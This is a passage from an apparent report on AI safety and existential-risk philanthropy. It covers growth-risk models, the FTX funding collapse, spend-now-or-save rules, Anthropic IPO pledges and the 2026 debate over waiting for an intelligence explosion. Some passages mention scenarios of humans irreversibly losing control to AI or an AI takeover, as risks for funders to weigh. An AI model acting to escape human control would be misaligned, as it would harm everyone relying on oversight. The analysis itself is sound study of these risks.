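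g × (β − α)(γ − 1) ÷ (β + γ − 1)

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In an illustrative case with α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and 2% growth, risk starts at 0.1% a year today and grows 2% a year for about 25 years before it begins to fall. It falls much more slowly than it rose. In the long run, its rate of decline approaches 0.4% a year, at which risk takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption by then grows at only 0.8% a year, because the rest of the gain is spent on safety. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

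On these figures, a sudden ten-year leap in all the world's technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assumed that a package costing the United States less than $400 billion would cut this decade's risk by 0.1 points. That would raise the chance of survival by about 0.065 points, nearly a tenth as much as the ten-year leap. Both estimates rest on assumed numbers, but for a funder with a limited budget, targeted work looks much easier to buy than general growth.

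### When does faster growth not help?

Whether risk rises and then falls depends on the exponents. If γ is 1 or less, people never become willing to give up enough consumption, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Unless consumption falls to zero, catastrophe is also certain if α is at least as large as β, because new technology then creates danger faster than sacrifices can remove it. In a 2020 version of the work, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if a larger economy adds a lot of risk and returns to research diminish quickly.

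Faster growth also has to be balanced between safety and dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up. The yearly risk is (1 + t)^(k − 2), where t is time and k is how fast the technology advances. The total risk is finite if k is below 1, so humanity may survive, but it becomes infinite if k rises above 1, which makes survival impossible. Speeding up AI development while safety research continues at its old pace looks more like this example than like their main model.

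No one can count on an ideal planner, because each country bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and so has a reason to leave safety to the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result if it were severe and lasted long enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the same exception for a lack of coordination.

The model can also fail if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of when it is run, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while never doing the most dangerous ones lowers it. If running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk. Good safety policy can still make faster progress the safer choice in this version of the model, but this depends partly on one safety measure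 protecting against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens can protect against many experiments at once, but protective equipment in one laboratory doesn't make experiments in another any safer.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies this distinction to an AI company. Each month of operating the current model carries some danger, and so does each step to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of operation and leaves the danger from the steps unchanged, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make the models safer.

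Gan's scenario uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. The strongest model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the proposed monthly limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 months with all the company's computing power. If a rival's progress limits the delay to a year, no plan can meet both the danger limit and the deadline unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If research is about a fifth more productive than this minimum, the company can do the safety research first and then repeat the original development path, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%.

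Delay is very valuable in this scenario because researchers learn during it. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the 8% illustrates what a pause might achieve and is not a forecast.

In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this as a case against pausing technology, but it also quotes their warning that faster growth can increase the risk from new experiments. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they offer no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

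*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that if societies care more about safety as they get richer, safety may already deserve more attention than faster growth. It adds that steering research towards protective technologies for a few years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. General growth will not produce those technologies in time if AI arrives within ten years, so funders have a reason to pay for them directly.

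### What if the danger never ends?

Risk that rises and then falls would make the coming decades unusually important. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will fall. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

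v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, but at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. This adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, and survivors can expect five centuries' worth of value, including the present one. The work is therefore worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. If the risk were 2%, cutting it by a tenth would add only 0.2 percentage points, but survivors could expect 50 centuries' worth of value, so the work would still be worth 0.1 centuries.

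Reducing risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the continuing risk is high. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5 centuries if the risk per century is 0.2%, but only 0.005 centuries if it is 20%. So someone who believes that humanity will always be in great danger should value making this century slightly safer less, because another catastrophe will probably follow soon.

In the same model, lasting reductions in risk are worth more than temporary ones. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, starting from 20%, is worth 0.56 centuries, more than five times as much as cutting it in this century alone. This favours lasting knowledge and institutions, much as Ord's essay did. Thorstad accepts that an institution might reduce risk for several centuries but doubts that anything people do today will still be reducing it in the very distant future.

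*High risk, low reward* argues that people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable need the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the danger is high now but will soon become very low. The paper calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then drops. The table gives the results in centuries of value.

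| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 |

His text gives 160 for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16. The value is very large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. After 20 dangerous centuries, hardly anyone would be left to benefit from the safer period that followed.

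Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall unconvincing. A united humanity might take the risks more seriously, but many countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would make each government's stake at most 20 times larger. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord put natural risks at only one in ten thousand over the next century, out of a total of one in six. An engineered disease or a hostile AI might also reach the other planets.

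Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, though he criticised an early version for treating consumption rather than technology as the source of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model uses technology, and they believe this answers his criticism. But Thorstad also points out that safety technology can be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. The 2024 model leaves this out, because spending on safety can only lower risk in it. It also assumes good policy, which Thorstad doubts governments will provide.

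Advanced AI is the most direct reason to expect a short period of danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the danger from superintelligent AI does not recur every century. People will avoid extinction from such AI if it proves impossible or if they survive its arrival. The author takes this to suggest a decent chance of surviving AI in the long run. A well-behaved superintelligence might then deal with other risks, including engineered pandemics. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too large a question for his paper, which leaves a big gap because many of the people he is answering consider AI the greatest risk.

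The hypothesis that the danger will be short-lived doesn't have to be likely to affect priorities. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, this possibility alone makes a one-tenth cut in today's risk worth 16 centuries. To bring that value down to 1 century, Thorstad would have to show that the chance is below about 0.6%, and doubts about the arguments for the hypothesis don't show that. But a funder who relies on this calculation should choose projects that would help if the danger is short-lived. Valuing existential-risk research for the sake of people alive today doesn't depend on which side is right.

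### The money expected in 2022

Funders also have to forecast money over much shorter periods, and they got this badly wrong in 2022. That February, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched a fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give up to $1 billion. Aschenbrenner was on its team of four.

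Other people soon included the money in their plans. CryptoGlobe's *Billion Dollar Philanthropy* (2022) opened with the $1 billion figure and reported that Bankman-Fried hoped to give more than that over the next few years. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) noted that even $100 million a year would put the fund at a similar level to Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of this kind of work.

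The FTX Future Fund was especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. On its application form, it asked how much a project could use each year "at maximum scale down the road". It also wanted professionals, academics and students to leave their current work for problems that mattered to the long-term future. It received about 1,700 applications in its first open round.

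FTX collapsed that November. Customers with deposits at the exchange faced severe hardship, as EA Forum's *Future Fund* page acknowledged at the time. The field lost several hundred million dollars a year, but most of this was money that organisations had hoped for and did not yet have, so the loss mainly affected their plans.

The fund's priorities suggest which plans were most vulnerable to a loss of funding. A new organisation designed to spend $20 million a year by 2025 can't do much with one year's grant. Someone who has left a career expecting several years' support is in a similar position. But a researcher who had already published her results kept everything she had produced with the money.

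Field-building is the work that an argument from growth most favours, but it was also vulnerable to the funding shortage of 2023, which left little money to employ newly trained people. In the training example, if only half of the extra researchers can get a salary, *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Training then takes five years to break even instead of three, and across the early and late cases it is worth less than doing the research directly.

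Someone who correctly predicted in early 2022 that AI safety would attract $1 billion a year within five years could still have run out of money in 2023. Training is safer when it teaches skills that other employers will pay for, because a junior researcher who loses her grant can work elsewhere and return when the field has money again.

A second donor can make a new group more likely to finish its work. Suppose the group needs funding for three years, and its only donor has an 80% chance of being able to pay in any given year. The group then has a 51% chance of finishing (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it had two such donors, either of whom could cover the full cost each year, and their finances were independent, the chance would rise to 88%. In 2026, funders can be less independent than they look. Tallinn is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, but Moskovitz, who with his wife provides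 most of Coefficient Giving's money, also contributes to it.

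## Should a funder spend now or invest and give later?

A funder with $10 million can pay for research this year, or invest the money and give away whatever it is worth later. Saving looks attractive in a field short of researchers and grantmakers, because there could be more people to use the money later. But by then other donors may have paid for the best work, or the catastrophe may have happened.

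### A rule for choosing when to give

With logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth k/x, where x is what everyone together spends on the problem. The formula can compare two dates as well as two areas of research. Four numbers describe what changes between now and the later date:

- R is the growth of the funder's money. If R is 10, each dollar she saves becomes ten.
- g is the growth of everyone's spending on the problem.
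- e is the change in what one of her dollars buys, compared with other people's dollars.
- p is the chance that the money can still help.

A dollar given now does k/x of good. A saved dollar becomes R dollars, each buying e times as much, in a field that spends g times as much, so

value of a saved dollar = p × R × e × k / (g × x)

This is more than k/x, which makes saving the better choice, when

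R × e × p > g

In the table, e is 1 and there is an even chance that the money can still help.

| R | g | R × e × p | Saved dollar's value, if a dollar given now is worth 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | Spend |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | Save |
| 10 | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | Spend |

Her money grows tenfold every time, so a good investment isn't enough to justify waiting.

Gains that every donor shares don't raise e. If AI let everyone's dollar buy ten times as much research, the field would have ten times as much of it, and with logarithmic returns each extra piece would be worth a tenth as much. A funder gains only if she finds bargains that others miss, or if her later grants affect more important decisions.

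The rule also assumes that she is too small to change x by herself. If one donor instead pays for everything, she should divide her money in proportion to k, as with areas A and B, after multiplying the later k by p. If both periods matter equally and p is 0.5, she should spend two-thirds now, whatever R is. A higher R makes each saved dollar worth more later, but it also means she needs to save fewer dollars, and the two effects cancel when returns to spending are logarithmic.

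### The case for patience

Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the growth model of existential risk, has also studied how a "patient philanthropist", who cares nearly as much about a benefit in 2100 as about one today, should spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes his model as having a constant interest rate, diminishing returns and a low discount rate, and as allowing for existential risk.

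An invented example shows how giving later can do more good. A donor invests her money for 50 years and earns 5% a year above inflation, while total spending on the problem she wants to fund grows 2% a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that a catastrophe makes her money useless. Over the 50 years, her money grows 11.5-fold (R) and total spending grows 2.7-fold (g), and the chance that no such catastrophe happens is 0.36 (p). A dollar invested and given at the end therefore does, on average, about one and a half times as much good as a dollar given now.

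Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the whole field's spending grew as fast, a funder who held back a grant in 2024 would have needed to multiply the money by six in two years to break even.

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adds an uncertain deadline. In its model, all AI safety donors act as one and decide once a decade how much to spend, without knowing when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or how much research would make it safe. If they have funded too little research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend the remaining money on other good things, whose value rises with the logarithm of the amount spent.

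| Median date for AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | At most 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the model's spending rates are low even with AGI ten years away, partly because Dickens assumes that donors value money left over after AGI. In an earlier draft he gave leftover money no value, and the optimal spending each decade was much higher, sometimes all of the money. So a funder has to decide what she thinks money will be worth after AGI before she can use the 5% figure.

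The model also turns any amount of money into research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is. In response to a reader's question, Dickens tried a version with labour in place of money, in which the field had 1% of the labour it needed, could expand it by 20% a year, and expected AGI around 2050. The best strategy in this version was to put all its labour into expansion until 2050, even though AGI would arrive before the field did any safety research in half of the possible futures. This was because so small a field would probably have failed in those futures anyway.

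### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model for a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. She has three stocks. Money earns interest until she spends it. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the control that safety-minded people have over AI development, whether through laws or through personal connections. With Cook's best guesses, the stocks change each year as follows:

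change in money = interest − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = c × (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 − 25% of existing influence

The exponents produce steep diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more research, and doubling it on influence produces only 15% more influence, which is a reason to spread spending over many years. Influence also has a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the companies the funder has persuaded may fall behind others. The factor c falls as more groups compete for the same companies' attention, and Cook guessed that influence would eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015.

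Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how sharply the odds improve around that point. The curve is S-shaped, so extra work helps most at middling levels of preparedness and little when the field is very unprepared or already well prepared. A computer program searches for the spending plan that gives the best chance of success across all the dates when AGI might arrive, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes and similar setbacks.

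The table gives the approximate share of her money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. For hard problems with later dates, the figures vary slightly between parts of Cook and Corlouer's text.

| How hard AGI safety is | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

One estimate is that donors were spending at most 3% a year, less than any figure in the table. If the problem is hard and AGI is close, the funder should spend very fast because she won't have a later opportunity. If it is hard and AGI is far off, she should save until she can afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve.

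How much better timing helps depends on the median date and the difficulty of the problem. If the median date is 2030 and the difficulty is medium, the best plan raises the modelled chance of success by a relative 39% (from 10% to about 14%, for example) compared with spending 4% a year forever. If the median date is 2050 and the problem is hard, the gain is less than 2%, so a funder who believes that needn't worry much about her spending rate.

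They also tested a "fire alarm", a late warning of exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder can spend 10% of her money in the last six months, her expected success rises by 36%. If she has a year's warning and can spend 20%, it rises by 56%. In their results, a warning slightly favoured spending earlier rather than saving. Cook later wrote that if there will be many good uses for money after a warning, the main results, which assume no warning, probably recommend spending too fast. These two findings conflict, so the model gives little guidance on how much to hold back for an emergency.

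Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other donors will respond, since they may save more if she spends early. This makes the problem a game, which is much harder to solve. Trammell's own work treats it as a simple game, which is one reason he reached different conclusions. He also found mistakes he considered large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. For example, the value of spending after the warning depended on whether the user measured money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that this error did not affect the main results, and that treating the field as one big funder was close enough to the truth for AI risk. The second defence is weaker in 2026 because funding is becoming less concentrated.

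The inputs are out of date too. Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, a few weeks before FTX collapsed, and Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion made up more than half of the wealth they counted. They assumed that at least $4 billion of the total was available for AI safety. They used a forecast with a median AGI date of 2040, then 18 years away. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI is now 12 years away, which falls between the first two columns of the table, and Kokotajlo's 2030 is closer than any date they tested. Cook spent "at least five minutes" on each input, and sometimes no more. The general pattern is still useful, in that a nearer date raises the best spending rate most when the problem is hard.

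### Is it worth paying for better forecasts?

If the best spending rate depends so much on when AGI arrives, a funder might first pay someone to improve her estimate of that date. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to ask how much this would help. He compared a forecast with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039.

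A funder who went from being almost certain of the later date to almost certain of the earlier one could raise her expected success by about 40% by changing her spending plan. If her view changed in the opposite direction, the gain was about 20%. His summary rounds these figures. The main model gave 35% and 20%, and a second model, about building up a team's capacity to do safety work, gave 45% and 18%.

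She gained almost nothing from changing her mind by less than 10 percentage points. A funder who already gives both forecasts similar weight would also gain little from modest changes. So a new forecasting study is most useful to someone who is very confident and might be wrong. In 2022 Cook thought donors were spending too slowly even for the later date, which meant they could spend more without settling the question.

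### How much new money could arrive?

The rule depends heavily on g, which became slightly easier to estimate in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The shares sold at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others can still claim. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money from the company. The table uses the $83 price for the Anthropic rows and adds the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% in OpenAI, valued at OpenAI's spring 2026 price.

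| Source | Value | Is the money committed? | When could charities get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but it owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges and Anthropic's matching shares | $66 billion | Firmly, once a charity holds the shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | Not legally | Mostly by November 2027, if the founders choose |
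| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | The foundation already owns the stake | When the foundation decides |

The founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, but Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The staff programme looks firmer because about half of the employees take part and Anthropic adds one or three shares for every share pledged. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, as Dina reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Some will use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants. US law doesn't require these accounts to pay out anything in a given year, so money legally committed to charity may not reach a researcher for decades.

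These values move with share prices. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the latest private price. A month later the pledge was worth about 40% more. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%.

Not all of the money will go to existential risk, either. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes global health and animal welfare groups preparing for donations too. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that leading US AI firms' valuations could increase intended giving across all causes by at least $37 billion a year. Anthropic's early gifts include $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area non-profits and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at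 non-profits. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", which is a reason for funders to count only part of any pledge.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety funding, guessed before the share sale that nearly $100 billion was available for AI safety, mostly from Anthropic, though he said another reasonable person thought it was about $40 billion. At 5% a year, the rate in Cook and Corlouer's lowest case, a $100 billion fund would spend $5 billion a year, almost three times the $1.85 billion on Manifund's list for 2026.

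The next table shows the values of g implied by the Anthropic commitments, which total $248 billion, if today's donors keep giving $1.85 billion a year. It leaves out the OpenAI Foundation.

| Share that goes to AI safety | New money a year, at $83 a share | g at that price | g if the shares rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, over ten years | $2.5 billion | 2.3 | 14 |
| 50%, over five years | $25 billion | 14 | 135 |

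The last column applies to a funder who hopes to multiply her money by investing in AI. If AI shares rise tenfold, the new donors' wealth does too. With R at 10, p at 0.5 and e at 1, saving is better only if g is below 5. That would require the new donors to give AI safety less than about $740 million a year at the $83 price, or 0.3% of what they have promised. They might well give so little in the first year or two, while most of them can't sell their shares. That looks much less likely over a decade, unless most of the promises go unfulfilled.

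### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, both of Forethought, argued for saving in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about early research. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow by perhaps 10 to 100 times. They would give away most of the money during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

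Carol N, writing for Manifund, replied in August that large donors should give away 30–50% of their current philanthropic budgets before the end of 2029. She attributed a figure of 5% to a draft by MacAskill. For a donor who provides all the funding, giving 5% by then is right if the years after 2029 deserve 19 times as much money as the years up to then, after allowing for the chance that the money can no longer help. Giving 30–50% is right if the later years deserve between one and 2.3 times as much.

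The two sides hardly disagree about returns (R). Carol N accepts that AI investments could do extremely well over the next few years. Stein-Perlman thinks a good investor can expect to more than double her money each year, but still advises donors to spend faster. One of Carol N's readers was more doubtful, and suggested that anyone who could find such returns so easily should start a trading firm. A tenfold rise from the $83 price would value Anthropic at $15 trillion. A hundredfold rise would value it at $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. Returns that large are possible only if AI transforms the economy, as MacAskill expects, or if the donor finds much smaller companies to invest in.

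An average return also leaves out the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a donor's shares rise a hundredfold and a 90% chance that they become worthless. The average return is tenfold, but she will probably have nothing to give. If the shares collapse, other donors who hold them will be poor too, and that is when her money would have done the most good. David Denkenberger commented that MacAskill hardly discussed risk.

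**Other donors.** Carol N's main objection concerns g. She imagines someone who gives $1 billion this year and provides half of all philanthropic funding. If that person waits for the money to grow to $10 billion, donors who now expect to give $100 billion a year will also be ten times richer, and the $10 billion will be 1% of the total. Ransohoff's estimate for all causes is $37 billion rather than $100 billion, which would raise the share to about 2.6%, still far below half. MacAskill and Davidson also list crowding out by new money as a problem for their case, so the disagreement is about its size.

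Stein-Perlman's argument for spending is similar. He estimated that there was about 30 times as much money available as existing AI safety organisations could use, and expected the value of the next dollar to fall by about half if yearly funding doubled. If future donors will want to fund the same work as today's funder, she doesn't have to save for it and should spend on work they will arrive too late to fund. The argument is weaker for a funder with unusual views. For example, new donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic may not want to pay for criticism of AI companies, so g for that work could stay low.

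MacAskill and Davidson argue for a high e partly because AI workers could do the work of staff whom organisations can't hire today. They also expect prices to shift so quickly that donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains". Those bargains would raise e in the rule, but cheap AI labour available to everyone would not. Stein-Perlman thought donors might be able to spend almost unlimited sums on AI labour, but he was very uncertain whether anyone could spend $10 billion on it well.

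MacAskill acknowledges that philanthropy may be impossible to expand quickly if people have to learn from one real-world attempt before making the next, because AI labour could not shorten the wait. Carol N thinks this is already the case, since new organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and donors need practice before they can give away huge sums well. Grants made now would therefore raise the value of later ones.

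Coefficient Giving claims that a dollar is worth more now than in two years, but a funder who saves hopes to have several dollars in 2028 for each one she holds back. If her money doubled in two years, waiting would still be right unless each later dollar was worth less than half as much as a dollar now. Coefficient hasn't published an estimate of how fast the value of a dollar falls.

MacAskill wants donors to keep giving. He sees good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best use of money will often be to prepare for faster and more effective giving later. Carol N replies that this is much the same as ordinary grantmaking, since a grant to a new organisation pays for research now and creates a group that can use more money in 2030. To prepare for later giving, the two sides would fund many of the same projects, such as training grantmakers,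 but would disagree about how many to fund. Forethought also mentions the risk that overspending attracts people who mainly want the money, or distorts the field.

Carol N argues that a donor could easily find more to fund. Her largest example is American elections, which she expects to cost $20 billion in 2026 and probably much more in 2028. But US charities can't legally pay for election campaigns, so most of that spending is open only to individuals using money they haven't already put into a foundation.

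MacAskill and Davidson think grants made after AGI arrives could still change how an intelligence explosion turns out, if people remain in control through much of it. Carol N doubts this, because she thinks handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment would itself look like a loss of human control. A comment on her post quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by then humanity will either have lost, so p is zero, or be winning with plenty of funding, so g is enormous.

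A third possibility is that humanity will be partway through an intelligence explosion, with the outcome undecided. MacAskill's case depends on money being useful at that stage, and how useful it is depends heavily on how long the stage lasts. A donor with three months to find projects will struggle to spend $10 billion well, while one with five years could do much better. The donor would also need to be able to sell her investments in time.

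The right time to spend is easier to judge for some research. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise a lot as AGI approaches, so he wants societies to build resilience well before then. Money released during a crisis would come too late for crop trials and pilot factories. A funder could delay her spending on AI and still have good reason to pay for these now.

Carol N later suggested that the two sides also have different priorities, with MacAskill caring less about preventing extinction, relative to other goals, than his critics do. He believes that if humanity survives, some possible futures would be far better than others, so steering towards the best of them could be more valuable than improving the odds of survival. It may be easier to see how to do that once the intelligence explosion has begun. A funder whose main aim is to prevent a takeover should give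 this reason to wait less weight, because her money has to take effect before one happens.

### Will she still give the money away?

A donor who plans to give in ten years may not follow through. She may come to care about other things, get used to being rich, or lose control of the money to heirs or colleagues. If there is a 5% chance each year that one of these happens, the chance that she carries out her plan after ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Both this risk and the risk that a catastrophe comes first lower p. Under the rule, an investment that grows tenfold is then worth only as much as one that grows sixfold without this risk.

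MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways for donors to bind themselves, such as irrevocably handing control to an independent foundation with a constitution. This prevents the donor from taking the money back, but also from correcting a mistake. For example, a foundation told to study today's AI systems might be of little use once a completely different design has replaced them. She could instead give it a broad purpose and a deadline for spending everything, leaving the choice of projects to trustees who would know more by then. But the trustees' values can change, and a broader purpose gives them more room to depart from hers.

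A donor-advised fund commits money to charity, but not to existential-risk research or to a spending date. For the Anthropic founders, even committing the money to charity is voluntary, so anyone estimating g for 2030 should guess the chance that they change their minds and reduce their $112 billion accordingly.

### Small donors

According to Forethought's summary, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One reason is that a large donor's giving lowers the value of her later grants. Someone who tried to give AI safety $5 billion this year would run out of good projects and people to assess them. A person with $5,000 can pay for a good project without affecting the field's returns, so she doesn't need to spread her giving over time to avoid waste.

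A small donor should also respond to what large donors do. If they follow MacAskill and hold money back, less will be spent now and more later, so g rises and she should give now. If they all spent heavily now and left nothing for the intelligence explosion, she would have more reason to save. That looks unlikely, because over $200 billion in promised shares has still to arrive.

She may also have practical reasons to give now. Small investors are often shut out of the investments with the highest returns, and a legal structure that commits her to giving later could cost more than the gift. An exception is a donor who knows little about the field and expects to choose much better in a year or two. For that donor, e could be well above 1 even if everyone else's dollar buys the same as before.

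### Should a safety funder own shares in AI companies?

The largest values of R come from investing in AI, and Mowshowitz objects that this speeds up the technology the donor is worried about. For a small investor the effect is tiny. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, so someone who bought $10 million of the new shares provided about 1/8,000 of the money. Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, although extra demand can raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise more. The objection is stronger when a foundation invests billions, or funds a young company that would otherwise fail to raise the money.

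One argument on the other side is that AI shares should do best if AI advances quickly, so a safety funder who held them would be richest when the danger was most urgent. This works badly as insurance if other safety donors hold the same shares, because the field would already have plenty of money if AI advanced quickly and very little if AI companies struggled.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, so Coefficient and Good Ventures give away their AI shares by default. According to KSL, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their own Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally.

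That policy removes most of a funder's reason to save. Cook and Corlouer took 8.5% a year as the historical return on shares in large American companies. At that rate, money takes about 28 years to grow tenfold. A funder who avoids AI shares and expects transformative AI around 2038 would have an R of only about 2.7 by then. If p is 0.5 and e is 1, she should save only if she expects total spending on the problem to grow by less than a third over those 12 years.

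## Which research can be left for AI systems to do?

A funder who waits may be able to buy research from AI systems by the hour, which is part of MacAskill's case for saving. Researchers at AI companies already hand much of their coding to AI agents, so some projects that safety researchers are working on now may be far cheaper in a few years. But people will need to have finished other projects by then to be able to tell whether the AI systems' research is any good.

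### How AI labour changes the three limits

Once AI systems can do research, money spent on compute buys labour as well as experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour running each AI research agent. At those rates, $1 million buys about 6,700 hours of human work or 250,000 hours of agent work. The $4 excludes the chip each agent used for its experiments, but even at a total of $8 an hour, an agent would cost about a nineteenth as much as a person.

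When AI agents do much of the research, the time people spend on the remaining work limits how many projects they can complete. Suppose a project takes 40 hours of coding and running experiments, and 10 hours of choosing the question and judging the results. If AI agents take over the 40 hours, one researcher can complete five times as many projects, and adding more agents won't raise that number. If she also needs 5 hours to check the agents' work, she can complete only 3.3 times as many. Shortening those 15 hours would then help more than adding agents.

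AI will hardly speed up some work. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expects that improvements to hardware and physical security will still take months or years. He also expects AI companies to be slow to change their habits or to give scarce compute to a safety method that needs a lot of it. Crop trials will also remain slow because the plants need time to grow.

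### Does AI add to human work or multiply it?

The value of research done today depends on how it will combine with the AI systems' work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities:

additive: total research = human work + AI work

multiplicative: total research = human work × AI multiplier

On the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. On the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems' work, so the systems achieve more when those people understand the subject better.

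Suppose people have done 20 units of work by the time AI systems can do research. In the table, the AI systems' additive contribution is just large enough for both models to produce the same total.

| AI multiplier | Total research | Gain from one more early human unit, additive | Gain from one more early human unit, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 2 (5%) |
| 10 | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 10 (5%) |
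| 100 | 2,000 | 1 (0.05%) | 100 (5%) |

With logarithmic returns, the benefit of early human work depends on the percentage it adds to total research. As AI improves, this work becomes almost worthless under the additive model but keeps its full value under the multiplicative model. When the multiplier is 10, a funder who gives the multiplicative model a 20% chance should still value early work at 1.4%, nearly three times the figure from the additive model alone.

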